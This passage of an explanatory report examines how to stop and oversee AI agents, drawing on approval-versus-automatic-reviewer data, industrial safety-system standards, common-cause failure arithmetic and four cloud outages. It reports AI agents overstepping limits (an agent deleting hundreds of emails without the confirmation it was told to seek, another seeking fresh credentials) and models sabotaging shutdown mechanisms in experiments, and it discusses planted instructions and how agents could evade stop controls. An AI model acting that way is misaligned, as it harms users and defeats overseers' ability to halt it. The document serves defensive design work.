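The last row of the table supports giving credit for restraint. A more reliable agent makes every barrier more effective, because fewer errors reach it. For harms that no barrier can recognise, such as the false claim for a lamp, the agent's judgement may provide most of the shop's protection.

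### Approval requests and automatic reviewers

People also delete databases by accident. Prisma's documentation warns about shadow databases because anyone with the right password can paste a database address into the wrong field. If TV4 is right, a person erased *The Challenge*. It would be unfair to expect an AI agent never to make a mistake when the alternative is a tired engineer with the same access.

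The usual compromise is to have the agent ask before each risky action, but this works badly if it asks too often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of such requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the company tested whether people still notice the dangerous ones. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. They refused about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

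An automatic reviewer, another AI model that checks the agent's proposed actions before they run, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic shows the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's commands but removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. Anthropic also removes the material the agent has read, which might contain a planted instruction. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one decides whether to block it.

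The testers in the experiment worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own data at risk, so they may have been less careful than an engineer guarding a company's orders. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the reviewer as part of its product. The reviewer also did better in Anthropic's comparison of real sessions. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic reviewer. But Anthropic did not assign users to the two groups at random, and people may choose manual approval for their riskiest work.

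Adding human review to automatic review would have helped very little in the experiment. People caught only six of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer missed, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If the two had failed independently, people would have caught about 16. The commands that the automatic reviewer missed seem also to have been harder for people to spot. Two reviewers judging the same text are therefore not independent barriers in the sense of the calculation above. A database role without permission to delete tables works differently because it doesn't judge the text.

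The automatic reviewer also falls well short of 99 per cent. In an earlier test on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, Anthropic found that it missed 17 per cent, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. It wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not mean that the agent can overwrite the PR's history. Anthropic does not offer the reviewer as a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes systems, and in its later announcement it still recommends that people check important production changes themselves.

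People may review an AI's actions better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some rejections must concern taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. For a database, this favours having a person review one list of changed rows before a merge rather than approve fifty separate commands.

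### What data would settle the question

A fair test of restraint requires counting tasks as well as accidents. Database hosts could record how many tasks agents carried out with write access to live data, what permissions they held, how many destructive commands they sent, and how many of those commands were blocked by a barrier or later reversed by someone. The blocked commands matter most because they show what the agent would have done without the barrier. The hosts would also need the same figures for people doing similar work. Collecting some of this data is already feasible, since Neon can distinguish branches created by agents from those created by people.

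Such a record would have to be large. If errors are independent, it would take about 30,000 consecutive tasks without a destructive error to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below one in 10,000. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million. A busy host might collect that many, but the shop, at 15,000 tasks a month, would need more than sixteen years. The result would also apply only to the model tested, and OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra as its most capable model in eight weeks.

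## Separate stop controls and stop controls built into the platform

When permissions and an agent's own restraint have both failed, people need a way to halt it. Typing a request into the conversation is the simplest way to tell an agent to stop, but it is not a stop control. Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, learned this in February 2026.

### The deleted inbox

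Yue had told OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its owner's computer, to ask for confirmation before acting on her email. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported for Fortune that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting messages without asking. Yue tried to stop it from her phone, failed, and ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she later wrote to the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host", meaning she ended its programs on that computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

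The likely cause was a routine process called compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches the limit, the program around the model replaces earlier text with a summary. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that the real inbox was perhaps too large for the agent, which set off compaction, and Yue's instruction seems to have been lost in the summary. She had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and did not know whether she had missed one.

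A rule given in conversation can disappear without anyone withdrawing it. A new message sent during the task works only if it reaches the model and the model acts on it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, explains why messaging the model is a poor way to intervene. A model only produces text requesting an action, and an ordinary program carries the action out. A typed "stop" therefore depends on what the model produces next, while revoking a password or closing a connection works on the program regardless of the model's output.

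Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4 from 2025. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs so that they could finish a task, even when the researchers told them to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's messages, made most models more likely to resist. Resistance seems rare outside such tests. Perez examined 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found two in which a system resisted being stopped.

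Agents can also obey too easily. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. A stop control therefore needs to check who is using it, with a check that runs outside the agent.

### Separate safety systems in industry

Refineries and chemical plants normally use one system to run a process and another to shut it down. Suppose a plant keeps a tank topped up with solvent. Its basic process control system reads a level sensor and adjusts a valve on the filling pipe. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the control system keeps filling the tank until it overflows.

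Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* describes the usual protection for such a tank. A safety instrumented system has its own level sensor, its own logic solver (the computer that triggers the shutoff) and its own valve. Its only function is to stop the flow when the level passes a limit. Engineers commonly design these systems so that a loss of power or signal also shuts the process down.

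The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems, and issued a second edition in 2016. The first edition (IEC, 2003) requires the control system to be separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety system. According to a note in that edition, independence is adequate if neither a failure of the ordinary functions nor programming access to them can cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. Engineers must also assess whether one event could disable both systems, such as a deposit that might plug both a relief valve and a sensor.

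After the safety system shuts the process down, it must normally keep the process shut down until somebody performs a reset. The plant also needs a manual stop, such as an emergency button, that operates the valves independently of the logic solver, unless the engineers' safety specification provides otherwise.

Separate equipment does not guarantee independence. In Control Engineering's example, a plant replaces a tank with a smaller one, but nobody changes the sensors' range. Both sensors now give wrong readings, even if they use different technology and different people calibrated them.

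### Why the ordinary control system gets limited credit

Engineers rate a safeguard by its risk reduction factor, the number by which it divides the frequency of an accident. A safeguard with a factor of 10 fails one time in ten when it is needed. IEC 61511 limits an ordinary control system to a factor of at most 10 when it acts as a safeguard.

Suppose faults elsewhere in the plant would overfill the tank once a year without safeguards, and the company will accept one overflow in 1,000 years. The safeguards must then cut the overflow rate by a factor of 1,000. An automatic cut-off programmed into the control system can cut it by a factor of 10, so a separate safety system has to cut it by a further factor of 100. Multiplying the factors is valid only if the safeguards fail independently.

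Ed Marszal, who runs the safety consultancy Kenexis and has contributed to the American committee on the standard since 1994, explains in a podcast that the control system may have caused the emergency. If its sensor has failed, it cannot use that sensor to detect the resulting emergency. The control system is also exempt from the standard's design rules. A company that wants more credit has to build the control system to those rules, which Marszal says generally makes a plant impossible to run because staff would need formal approval each time they changed a setting.

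The 2016 edition also limits how much of the protection can depend on the control system. In any one accident sequence, the control system can account for the cause and one safeguard, or for two safeguards if the cause lies elsewhere. Marszal's own analysis supports this limit. Two safeguards that share only the control system's central processor can reach a combined factor of 100, but the shared processor prevents them from reaching 1,000. A standby controller does not count as independent because it shares some parts and software with the main controller and takes over only if the equipment detects the main controller's fault.

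The software platform that runs an AI agent resembles the ordinary control system. It starts the agent, passes on its requests and changes often. A stop control inside that platform therefore deserves some credit, but a company should not rely on it alone where a failure would be very harmful. The figure of 10 does not apply to agent platforms, because engineers chose it for plant equipment and agent platforms have no comparable record of failures. An agent may also look for a way around a stop control, which a faulty valve cannot do.

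The refund agent has equivalents of the sensor, logic solver and valve. The sensor could be the payment provider's record of money sent, which is better than the shop's refunds table because the agent's requests create the entries in that table. The logic solver could be a short program in a separate cloud account that compares each hour's payments with a limit. The valve would be the power to suspend the payment key. If a developer put the same wrong limit in this program and in the stored procedure that approves refunds, they would fail together, like the sensors on the smaller tank.

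### Where to cut off an agent

A plant can stop the flow into a tank at one valve, but an agent's work may be spread over several computers and companies. Perez lists six places to halt it, from the model down to the electricity supply, and finds that none of them stops everything. An organisation that runs its own agent can usually arrange four cuts:

| Cut | What it stops | What it can leave running | Who should hold the switch |
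|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | New steps by that copy of the agent | Sub-agents, scheduled jobs, requests already sent | Staff on duty, using an account the agent cannot use |
| Its credentials | New requests that use them, from any machine | The agent, sub-agents with other credentials, jobs already accepted | The administrator of each service that accepts them |
| Its network route | Requests sent by that route, whatever credential they carry | Work on the agent's own machine, queued jobs elsewhere | Network staff with a separate way in |
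| Its machine | Every program on that machine | Copies and sub-agents elsewhere, queued jobs elsewhere | The owner of the cloud account or the hardware |

Yue stopped OpenClaw by ending its processes. An ended process cannot call the model again, because the operating system has removed it from memory. But an agent may have started sub-agents as separate processes, which can keep running after it ends. Many platforms also restart programs that disappear, to recover from crashes, so staff have to turn off the restart as well. Running an agent and its sub-agents in one container helps, because stopping the container ends everything inside it.

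Revoking a credential affects every copy of the agent that uses it, including copies that staff don't know about. For the shop, this means suspending the payment key. The agent keeps running and may look for another credential, as the PocketOS agent did. If it has given sub-agents their own tokens, staff need a record of those tokens to revoke them too. The agent must not be able to create credentials, or it could replace the revoked ones. Some services also keep accepting a revoked credential for a time.

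Blocking an agent's network traffic stops it from using even credentials that nobody knew it had. A firewall or proxy refuses all traffic from the agent's machine. If the model runs on a provider's servers, this also cuts the agent off from the model. Firewalls often let open connections continue after a rule changes, so staff may have to close those separately. Staff also need a connection that the block does not affect, or they will lock themselves out.

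Agents may also be able to communicate with each other. In OpenAI's hacking test of July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through a shared store of software components, which they were meant to read but not change. Perez counts this channel as another place to intervene, and found no law or official standard that covers it.

Switching off the machine is simple, but it also stops the other programs running there and may damage the logs that staff need to find out what happened. Staff switch off a virtual machine through the cloud account, and an agent with a credential for that account could start another machine.

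The shop should suspend the payment key first, because that stops payments most directly, and then end the agent's process. A payment that the provider has already accepted may still go through.

Probably no one at the shop could make all these cuts alone, and the person who first notices a problem may be unable to make any of them. California dealt with a similar problem after a 2012 refinery fire in Richmond. It required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to give the qualified operator in charge of a unit the authority to order one. The shop could go further and let any clerk pause refunds, since a needless pause does little harm, while letting only developers switch off the machine.

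### The case for integration

A separate stop control can fail through neglect. It has its own accounts, passwords, network rules and updates, and each link between it and the agent is another thing that can break. If staff use it once in two years, they may discover during an emergency that a password has expired. A stop control on the platform they use every day is more likely to work and easier to find.

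People may not use a stop button even when one is within reach. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference, but they show how much can depend on whether people think of the button.

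Industry has not settled on complete separation. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide for companies that buy control and safety systems, describes several degrees of separation between the two. In an air-gapped plant, they share no equipment or network. An interfaced plant adds a simple data link between them. An integrated plant keeps separate logic solvers but puts them on a common network, sometimes with one workstation for programming both. A common system runs control and safety functions in the same logic solver. In 2017, integrated systems were becoming more widespread, but there were still few common systems.

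An outside body can certify these combined products, but only if the two functions are kept separate inside the equipment. Manufacturers may use separate processors, different hardware and software for each function, and separate modules for the sensors and valves. Safety messages can travel over a shared network using a method called a black channel, in which the devices at each end detect lost, late or altered messages without relying on the network to do so.

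Certification of a combined system can be better evidence of independence than the use of two separate devices. The 61508 Association explains that buying from two suppliers gives some implicit assurance that the systems won't share a fault. The maker of a combined system has to address shared faults explicitly, and the certifier examines the result. The two separate sensors on the smaller tank show how an implicit assumption of independence can fail.

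Control Engineering notes that integration also gives operators one clear picture of the process and makes it easier for engineers to program the steps that should follow a shutdown, such as stopping pumps. The whole system is easier to test in simulation, and fewer people need special training. If the control and safety systems share their readings, operators can compare the two level sensors and replace a faulty one before it causes trouble, and a dangerous reading from either sensor can close both valves.

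Kenexis reports that the next edition of IEC 61511 is set to drop the phrase requiring a manual shutdown, such as an emergency button, to be independent of the logic solver. Marszal would rather have engineers document the arrangement they use than run separate wiring to every valve out of habit.

A central software service can also stop one activity and leave the rest running, which a power switch cannot do. An identity service issues credentials to all of a company's agents, and a policy service decides which requests to allow. From one screen, a manager could pause the refund agent, block every agent from making payments, or stop refunds above £20 while allowing smaller ones. If the identity service records which sub-agents received authority from the refund agent, one command can apply to all of them.

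Without selective stop controls, an operator may have to shut off more than it needs to. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. People may also hesitate to use a stop control that halts much more than they want, and an agent can do a lot of damage while they decide.

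The main weakness of integration is that an intruder or a careless change may affect both systems at once. The 61508 Association warns that integration increases cyber security risks, and that the same team may design and maintain both systems. It therefore recommends separate documents and test procedures for the safety system, and preferably separate engineers. Even separate safety controllers are vulnerable if attackers can reprogram them. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, designed to reprogram such controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

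The argument from certified systems therefore supports integration only when the platform has comparable internal separation. A stop button on an agent platform's administration page may instead share its database, sign-in service and administrator accounts with the rest of the platform. One outage could then disable both the button and the platform, and an intruder with an administrator account could turn the agent back on.

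A company can get most of the benefits of both approaches by using the platform for everyday, selective stops and keeping at least one cruder stop control outside it. For the shop, the outside control could be a login at the payment provider that does not use the shop's own sign-in service. This costs little, but two managers need to have the login and practise using it.

### One-way and shared connections

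Even a separate stop control has to connect to the agent. In a one-way connection, the stop control can act on the agent, but the agent cannot write to the stop control. In a shared connection, both can write to the same place. The shop's original off switch was shared, because the agent could change the row that was supposed to stop it.

A one-way connection restricts commands and changes, but the stop control still needs information about what the agent is doing. IEC 61511 likewise lets control and safety systems exchange operating information if this doesn't compromise safety. Control Engineering describes a cautious way for the two systems to share a sensor. Engineers wire the sensor to the safety system, which powers it and passes its reading to the control system, so a broken control system cannot deprive the safety system of the reading. If the link between the two systems fails, the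 control system takes the safe action.

If the stop control is another AI model that reads the agent's messages, an instruction planted in those messages might cause it to let the agent continue, even though the agent has no permission to change the stop control. A stop control that only adds up payments avoids this risk but cannot detect false claims.

The people who maintain the stop control need access to it, and others can use the same route to get in, as happened in the Triton attack. A one-way design has to prevent the agent's credentials from giving access through either the maintenance route or the ordinary one.

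If a stop command gets lost on a one-way link, the agent keeps running, and the stop control may receive no sign that the command failed. Perez describes proposals for computer chips that work only while somebody periodically renews their authorisation. Software can work the same way. The stop control sends a permission that lasts a few minutes, and the agent's tools refuse requests once it expires. Cutting the link then stops the agent. However, any fault in the stop control also stops the agent, so the shop would have to expect more interruptions to legitimate refunds.

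### Moving the refund agent's off switch

The narrow database role described earlier prevents the refund agent from changing its own off switch. But the switch still depends on the order database, so an outage or a restored backup can keep it from working.

The developer can solve both problems by moving the switch to a small store in a separate cloud account. Managers sign in to it directly. The payment program can read the switch but cannot change it. The agent has no account there and no network route to it. Before sending each refund, the payment program runs a check like this:

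```python
def send_refund(refund):
    state = read_switch(timeout_seconds=2)  # None if there is no answer
    if state != "on":
        hold_for_review(refund)
        return
    pay(refund)
```

The payment program sends a refund only if the switch reads "on". If the switch is off, the data store does not respond or the value is invalid, it holds the refund. This applies the principle of fail-safe defaults to a stop control. The check is in the payment program because all refunds must pass through it. If the developer had put the check in the program that runs the agent, a forgotten sub-agent could have kept requesting refunds without reading the switch.

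The separate program that watches the payment provider's records is also allowed to turn the switch off, but not on. The agent then stays off until a person resets it, as with a plant's safety system. Restarting a program or restoring Monday's orders does not turn it back on. The manager's usual page can show the state of the switch beside the day's refunds, so staff still have only one page to check.

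The new design no longer has the advantage of checking the switch and recording the refund in a single transaction. The agent can still record a refund that the payment program holds, and somebody has to deal with it. A payment that passed the check just before the manager pressed the button will still go out. The shop also has a second system to maintain, and refunds stop whenever it is unavailable.

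The switch works only if the payment program responds to it. If an update accidentally removed the code that checks the switch, the manager could still log in to the payment provider and suspend the key. That login serves the same purpose as a plant's emergency button because it bypasses the shop's own software.

### Legal duties and official guidance

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build in a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets the people overseeing a system halt it in a safe state. This duty does not apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that recent amendments moved the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for those in the Act's Annex III and to August 2028 for those in Annex I. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the exact date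 for Annex III as 2 December 2027, instead of the original 2 August 2026.

Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I concerns products already under EU safety law. An agent that only handles refunds probably falls under neither, so Article 14 would not cover it.

Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state or specify who may order a halt and on what evidence. An introductory passage in the Act does call for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, which comes close to describing a one-way connection. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, but they may control only some of the places where the system can be cut off.

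Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has published an addendum on AI agents to the technical standard for government agencies. The addendum recommends kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning so that an agency can halt an agent quickly, contain the harm and restore the last known safe state. It also warns that if an agency doesn't properly decommission an agent, the agent may keep its access and continue to act. The addendum describes itself as best-practice guidance and is meant for government agencies rather than private companies.

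Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop. Three of these provide for stopping a system in operation: the EU Act, a South Korean law and a Vietnamese one. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnam requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. The United States has no AI law that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. A bill introduced in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to halt one after certain incidents.

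None of the 40 provides for a halt at several places at once, so a company might meet its legal duty with a button that ends one process but leaves the agent's sub-agents running.

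## How often a system and its stop control fail together

The two positions on stop controls disagree about how much it matters that an agent and its stop control share parts, such as a network, a sign-in service or a database. A stop control built into the platform is cheap and probably good enough if a single fault hardly ever affects both the agent and the control. If such faults are common, even a very reliable stop control gives little protection.

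### The arithmetic of shared faults

Suppose an agent platform develops a dangerous fault once every ten years on average. A fault is dangerous if the agent will then do serious harm unless somebody stops it. The stop control fails once in 100 uses. If the two fail independently, serious harm occurs 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once every 1,000 years on average.

If 5 per cent of the dangerous faults also disable the stop control, those faults alone cause harm 0.005 times a year. For the other 95 per cent, the stop control still fails once in 100 uses, which adds 0.00095. Harm then occurs about 0.006 times a year, six times as often as before.

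Let f be the yearly rate of dangerous faults, β the share of them that also disable the stop control, and q the chance that the stop control fails for reasons of its own. Then

harm per year = f × [β + (1 − β) × q].

Even with a perfect stop control (q = 0), the system and its control would still fail together f × β, or 0.005, times a year. When 5 per cent of faults are shared, further improvements to the control itself achieve very little.

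| Arrangement | Shared faults (β) | Stop's own failures (q) | Harm per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1 in 100 | 0.0010 | 1,000 years |
| Some shared parts | 5% | 1 in 100 | 0.0060 | 168 years |
| The same, with a stop ten times more reliable | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0051 | 196 years |
| The same, with a perfect stop | 5% | 0 | 0.0050 | 200 years |
| Half as many shared faults, ordinary stop | 2.5% | 1 in 100 | 0.0035 | 288 years |

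Safety engineers call β the beta factor. K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe it as perhaps the most widely used way to account for common-cause failures. They define it for identical parts that back each other up. If each part fails at a rate λ, shared-cause failures that affect all the parts occur at a rate βλ, and failures that affect only that part occur at a rate (1 − β)λ.

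For example, a plant may fit two identical shutoff valves in one pipe, so that either can stop the flow. Suppose each valve sticks 0.02 times a year and nobody notices until the yearly test. A stuck valve then stays unnoticed for six months on average, so one valve alone would fail about once in 100 emergencies. For the pair, with τ as the time between tests, the chance of failure is approximately

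[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2.

The first term covers valves that stick for unrelated reasons, and the second covers a cause they share. The pair fails about once in 7,500 emergencies if β is zero, once in 1,600 if it is 5 per cent, and once in 770 if it is 12 per cent. At 12 per cent, adding the second valve makes the plant about eight times safer, compared with 75 times if β is zero. A third identical valve would hardly help, because the model assumes that a common cause disables every copy.

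### Estimated and observed beta factors

Engineers have often had to guess β. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of 37 questions on topics such as physical separation and staff training. The answers give a β of 0.5 to 5 per cent for logic solvers and 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and valves.

Records from real plants suggest higher figures. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. It proposed beta factors of 11 to 20 per cent for equipment that the industry's data handbook had put at 5 to 7 per cent. For emergency shutdown valves, the figure rose from 5 per cent to 12 per cent. These figures are uncertain because, for certain types of equipment, some installations had no common-cause failures and others had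 many.

The 12 per cent figure is unsuitable for calculations about AI agents because it describes similar valves in similar conditions, whereas an agent and its stop control are different things that share some parts. It is more useful to know that engineers with decades of experience had assumed about half the dependence that Hauge and colleagues found. If the designer of the agent platform made the same mistake, and the true share was 12 per cent instead of 5, harm would occur once in 78 years instead of once in 168.

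Hauge and colleagues also left out two kinds of dependence that matter a great deal in software. They did not set out to count cascading failures, in which one part fails and causes the next to fail. They also recommend modelling known shared components separately. At one installation, for example, several shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. All of them took their power from the same hydraulic unit, which probably still had air in its lines after an overhaul. An engineer who knows about such a unit can estimate how often it fails, and β then covers only unidentified causes. A sign-in service that both an agent and its stop control use is also a known shared component.

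### Four cloud outages

Cloud companies have published unusually detailed accounts of large outages in which people lost some of the tools they needed for the repair. AI caused none of the four outages below.

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline when their shared backbone, the private network that links Facebook's data centres, failed. According to Facebook (2021), someone doing routine maintenance issued a command to assess the backbone's capacity, but it cut every connection in the backbone. A program that audits such commands should have blocked this one but had a bug. Communications of the ACM quoted a security expert who found it alarming that the audit program could be a single point of failure.

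The fault then spread to DNS, which turns a name such as facebook.com into a numerical address. Facebook's DNS servers withdraw from the internet when they can't reach the data centres, since that normally indicates a bad connection. With the backbone down, they withdrew even though they were still working. This broke many of the internal tools for investigating outages, which needed DNS. Facebook's out-of-band network, a second route to the equipment for use when the main one fails, was also down, and the company did not explain why. It had to send engineers to the data centres, where the security measures against intruders delayed them.

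Facebook's account gives no times, but other companies could observe the outage from outside. In *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, Martinho and Strickx reported a burst of routing changes at about 15:40 UTC. The name facebook.com stopped working around 15:50 and returned at 21:20, five and a half hours later.

The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025 spread through control data, the settings and policies that determine how other software behaves. The shared part was Service Control, which checks that each request to Google's services is authorised and within the customer's quota. Each region runs its own instance, but Google copies the policies to every region almost instantly. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's report in full.

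On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released the code one region at a time. The gradual release did not reveal the fault, because the faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy existed, and there was none yet. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the system. It reached every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly around the world.

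Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had built a "red button" to turn off the new check, but it took about 25 minutes from the start of the incident to get it ready and 40 minutes to finish applying it everywhere. In one large region, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they read from, and full recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Google's public status page also failed, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice.

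A longer outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) began at 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and ended at 14:20 the next day. The shared part was DynamoDB, a database service on which many of AWS's own services in Northern Virginia depend. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the software that updates DynamoDB's DNS record. For safety, AWS ran three independent copies of the updating program. One copy ran unusually slowly and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. Another copy then deleted that old list during cleanup. This left DynamoDB without an address, and none of the three copies could apply a new list, so people had to repair the record by hand.

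Engineers identified the problem by 00:38, got key internal tools working again by 01:15 and restored the DNS record by 02:25. Many customers had trouble signing in to the console from which they manage their systems until 01:25, and customers couldn't open AWS support cases until 02:40. The support site moved to another region as planned, and it would have bypassed the account-checking service if that service had failed to respond, but the service responded with invalid data, which locked legitimate customers out.

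Servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout. But the system that manages them must renew a lease on each physical machine every few minutes, and the renewals needed DynamoDB. When a lease ran out, the customers' servers on that machine could not change state until the machine got a new lease. AWS gives shutdown and reboot as examples of the actions this system tracks this way. An AI agent on such a server might therefore have kept working while the server's owner could not switch it off through AWS. The problem continued after AWS repaired DynamoDB, because so many machines needed new leases at once that the requests timed out, and AWS had no established procedure for this. AWS had renewed all the leases by 05:28.

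Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up traffic for many websites, had an outage on 5 December 2025 that began when staff used a kill switch. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers were gradually increasing the amount of each web request that its firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch designed to disable faulty firewall rules.

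Staff followed the written procedure and had used this switch several times before, but never on an "execute" rule, which runs a second set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the second set. A bug that had gone unnoticed for years then made later code crash when it tried to read the missing results.

At 08:47 UTC, Cloudflare sent a change through its global configuration system, which updates every server within seconds. By 08:48 the fault had reached all the affected servers. Customers who accounted for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic began to receive errors. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change through the same system at 09:11, and everything worked a minute later. Supporters of built-in controls can fairly point out that a slower, separate channel would have prolonged the errors.

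Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that security systems also kept staff from the tools they needed, both in December and in an outage on 18 November that lasted over two hours. Some internal systems had also failed. Prince's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025) reports that the November outage began with a change to a database's permissions. The outage disabled the test that Cloudflare uses to tell people from bots, which was part of its own login page. Customers who were not already logged in and had no access token could not change their settings.

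### What carries over to AI agents

In all four outages the harm was the loss of service, but for an AI agent, losing service is often the safe outcome. If the shop's payment provider goes down, the manager can't suspend the payment key, but the agent can't pay anyone either. A shared part is dangerous when its failure disables the stop control and leaves the agent able to act. The AWS outage came closest to this, because the servers kept running while their owners lost some of the means to control them. In the Facebook outage, an agent that worked through the backbone would have lost its connections too.

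Google's enforcement point, Service Control, failed closed. When it could not approve requests, customers received errors, perhaps including customers who wanted to stop a machine or cancel a credential. Google promised to make Service Control fail open in future. That may suit a quota check, but it would be a bad choice for the program that decides whether an agent may issue a refund. If one enforcement point handles both the agent's requests and the commands to stop the agent, the designer should let the stop commands through when the check is unavailable and hold everything else.

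The failure of a shared safeguard has already disrupted several AI models at once. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change disrupted a safety filter that supports all of Google's Gemini models (Google Cloud, 2026). For an hour and 58 minutes, customers in the affected regions had trouble using every version of Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform. Requests failed instead of passing through unfiltered, so the incident caused an outage but no lapse in safety. However, a company in those regions using several Gemini versions as backups for one another would have had trouble with all of them at the same time.

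The outages cannot be used to estimate β, because they became well known for their size and the companies do not publish how often their kill switches worked without trouble. The model also treats shared faults as accidents, but an agent can cause one, for example by overloading the database that holds its off switch. If an agent tries to avoid being stopped, as some models did in the shutdown experiments that Perez cites, the share of faults that affect the stop control depends partly on which shared faults the agent can find a way to cause.

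### Remedies and their costs

A separate management network lets staff reach equipment by a route that carries no ordinary traffic. It needs its own cables or mobile links, address lookup and sign-in service, because if it shares any of these with the main network, both may fail at the same time. A small company that rents its servers can't lay cables, but it can make sure that a manager can reach the payment provider directly from a phone on a mobile network.

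One drawback of emergency access is that each extra route is also a way in for intruders. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own security products, so an outage of those products can lock out the people who need to repair them. Only a handful of people could use its earlier emergency routes, which gave access to few tools. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built backup ways to authorise staff on 18 key services. Facebook, by contrast, judged that strong everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That reasoning is harder to apply to an agent that can send money, because every hour of delay may add to the loss.

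A second remedy is to design recovery so that it needs no new configuration. Servers that were already running kept working through the AWS outage because they had everything they needed. A plan that relied on starting new servers would have failed, as launches did not return to normal until 10:36 the next morning. Google's red button was also slow because engineers had to prepare and distribute a change during the emergency. A company can avoid such delays by keeping a spare server running and putting the stop mechanism in place beforehand, but it then pays for equipment that is idle most days.

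For ordinary settings, Cloudflare's software now keeps the last configuration that worked when a new one is unreadable. An off switch should not follow this rule, because the last readable value may be "on". The shop's payment program does not follow it.

Releasing control data gradually would probably have limited the damage at Google and Cloudflare. Both companies released new code in stages but sent settings everywhere at once. Cloudflare has since built a system called Snapstone, which sends a configuration change to part of the network, checks for problems, and automatically reverses the change if it finds any. Most of Cloudflare's internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly.

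Releasing changes in stages causes delay, which matters most for a stop command. If a company halts 1 per cent of its faulty agents and waits to see the result, the rest keep running. A sensible compromise is to release new permissions and new versions of the stop control in stages, but to apply a stop command everywhere at once if staff have already tested it. The Cloudflare outage shows that the tests need to cover each kind of target. The switch had been used on ordinary rules, but this had not shown what it would do to an "execute" rule.

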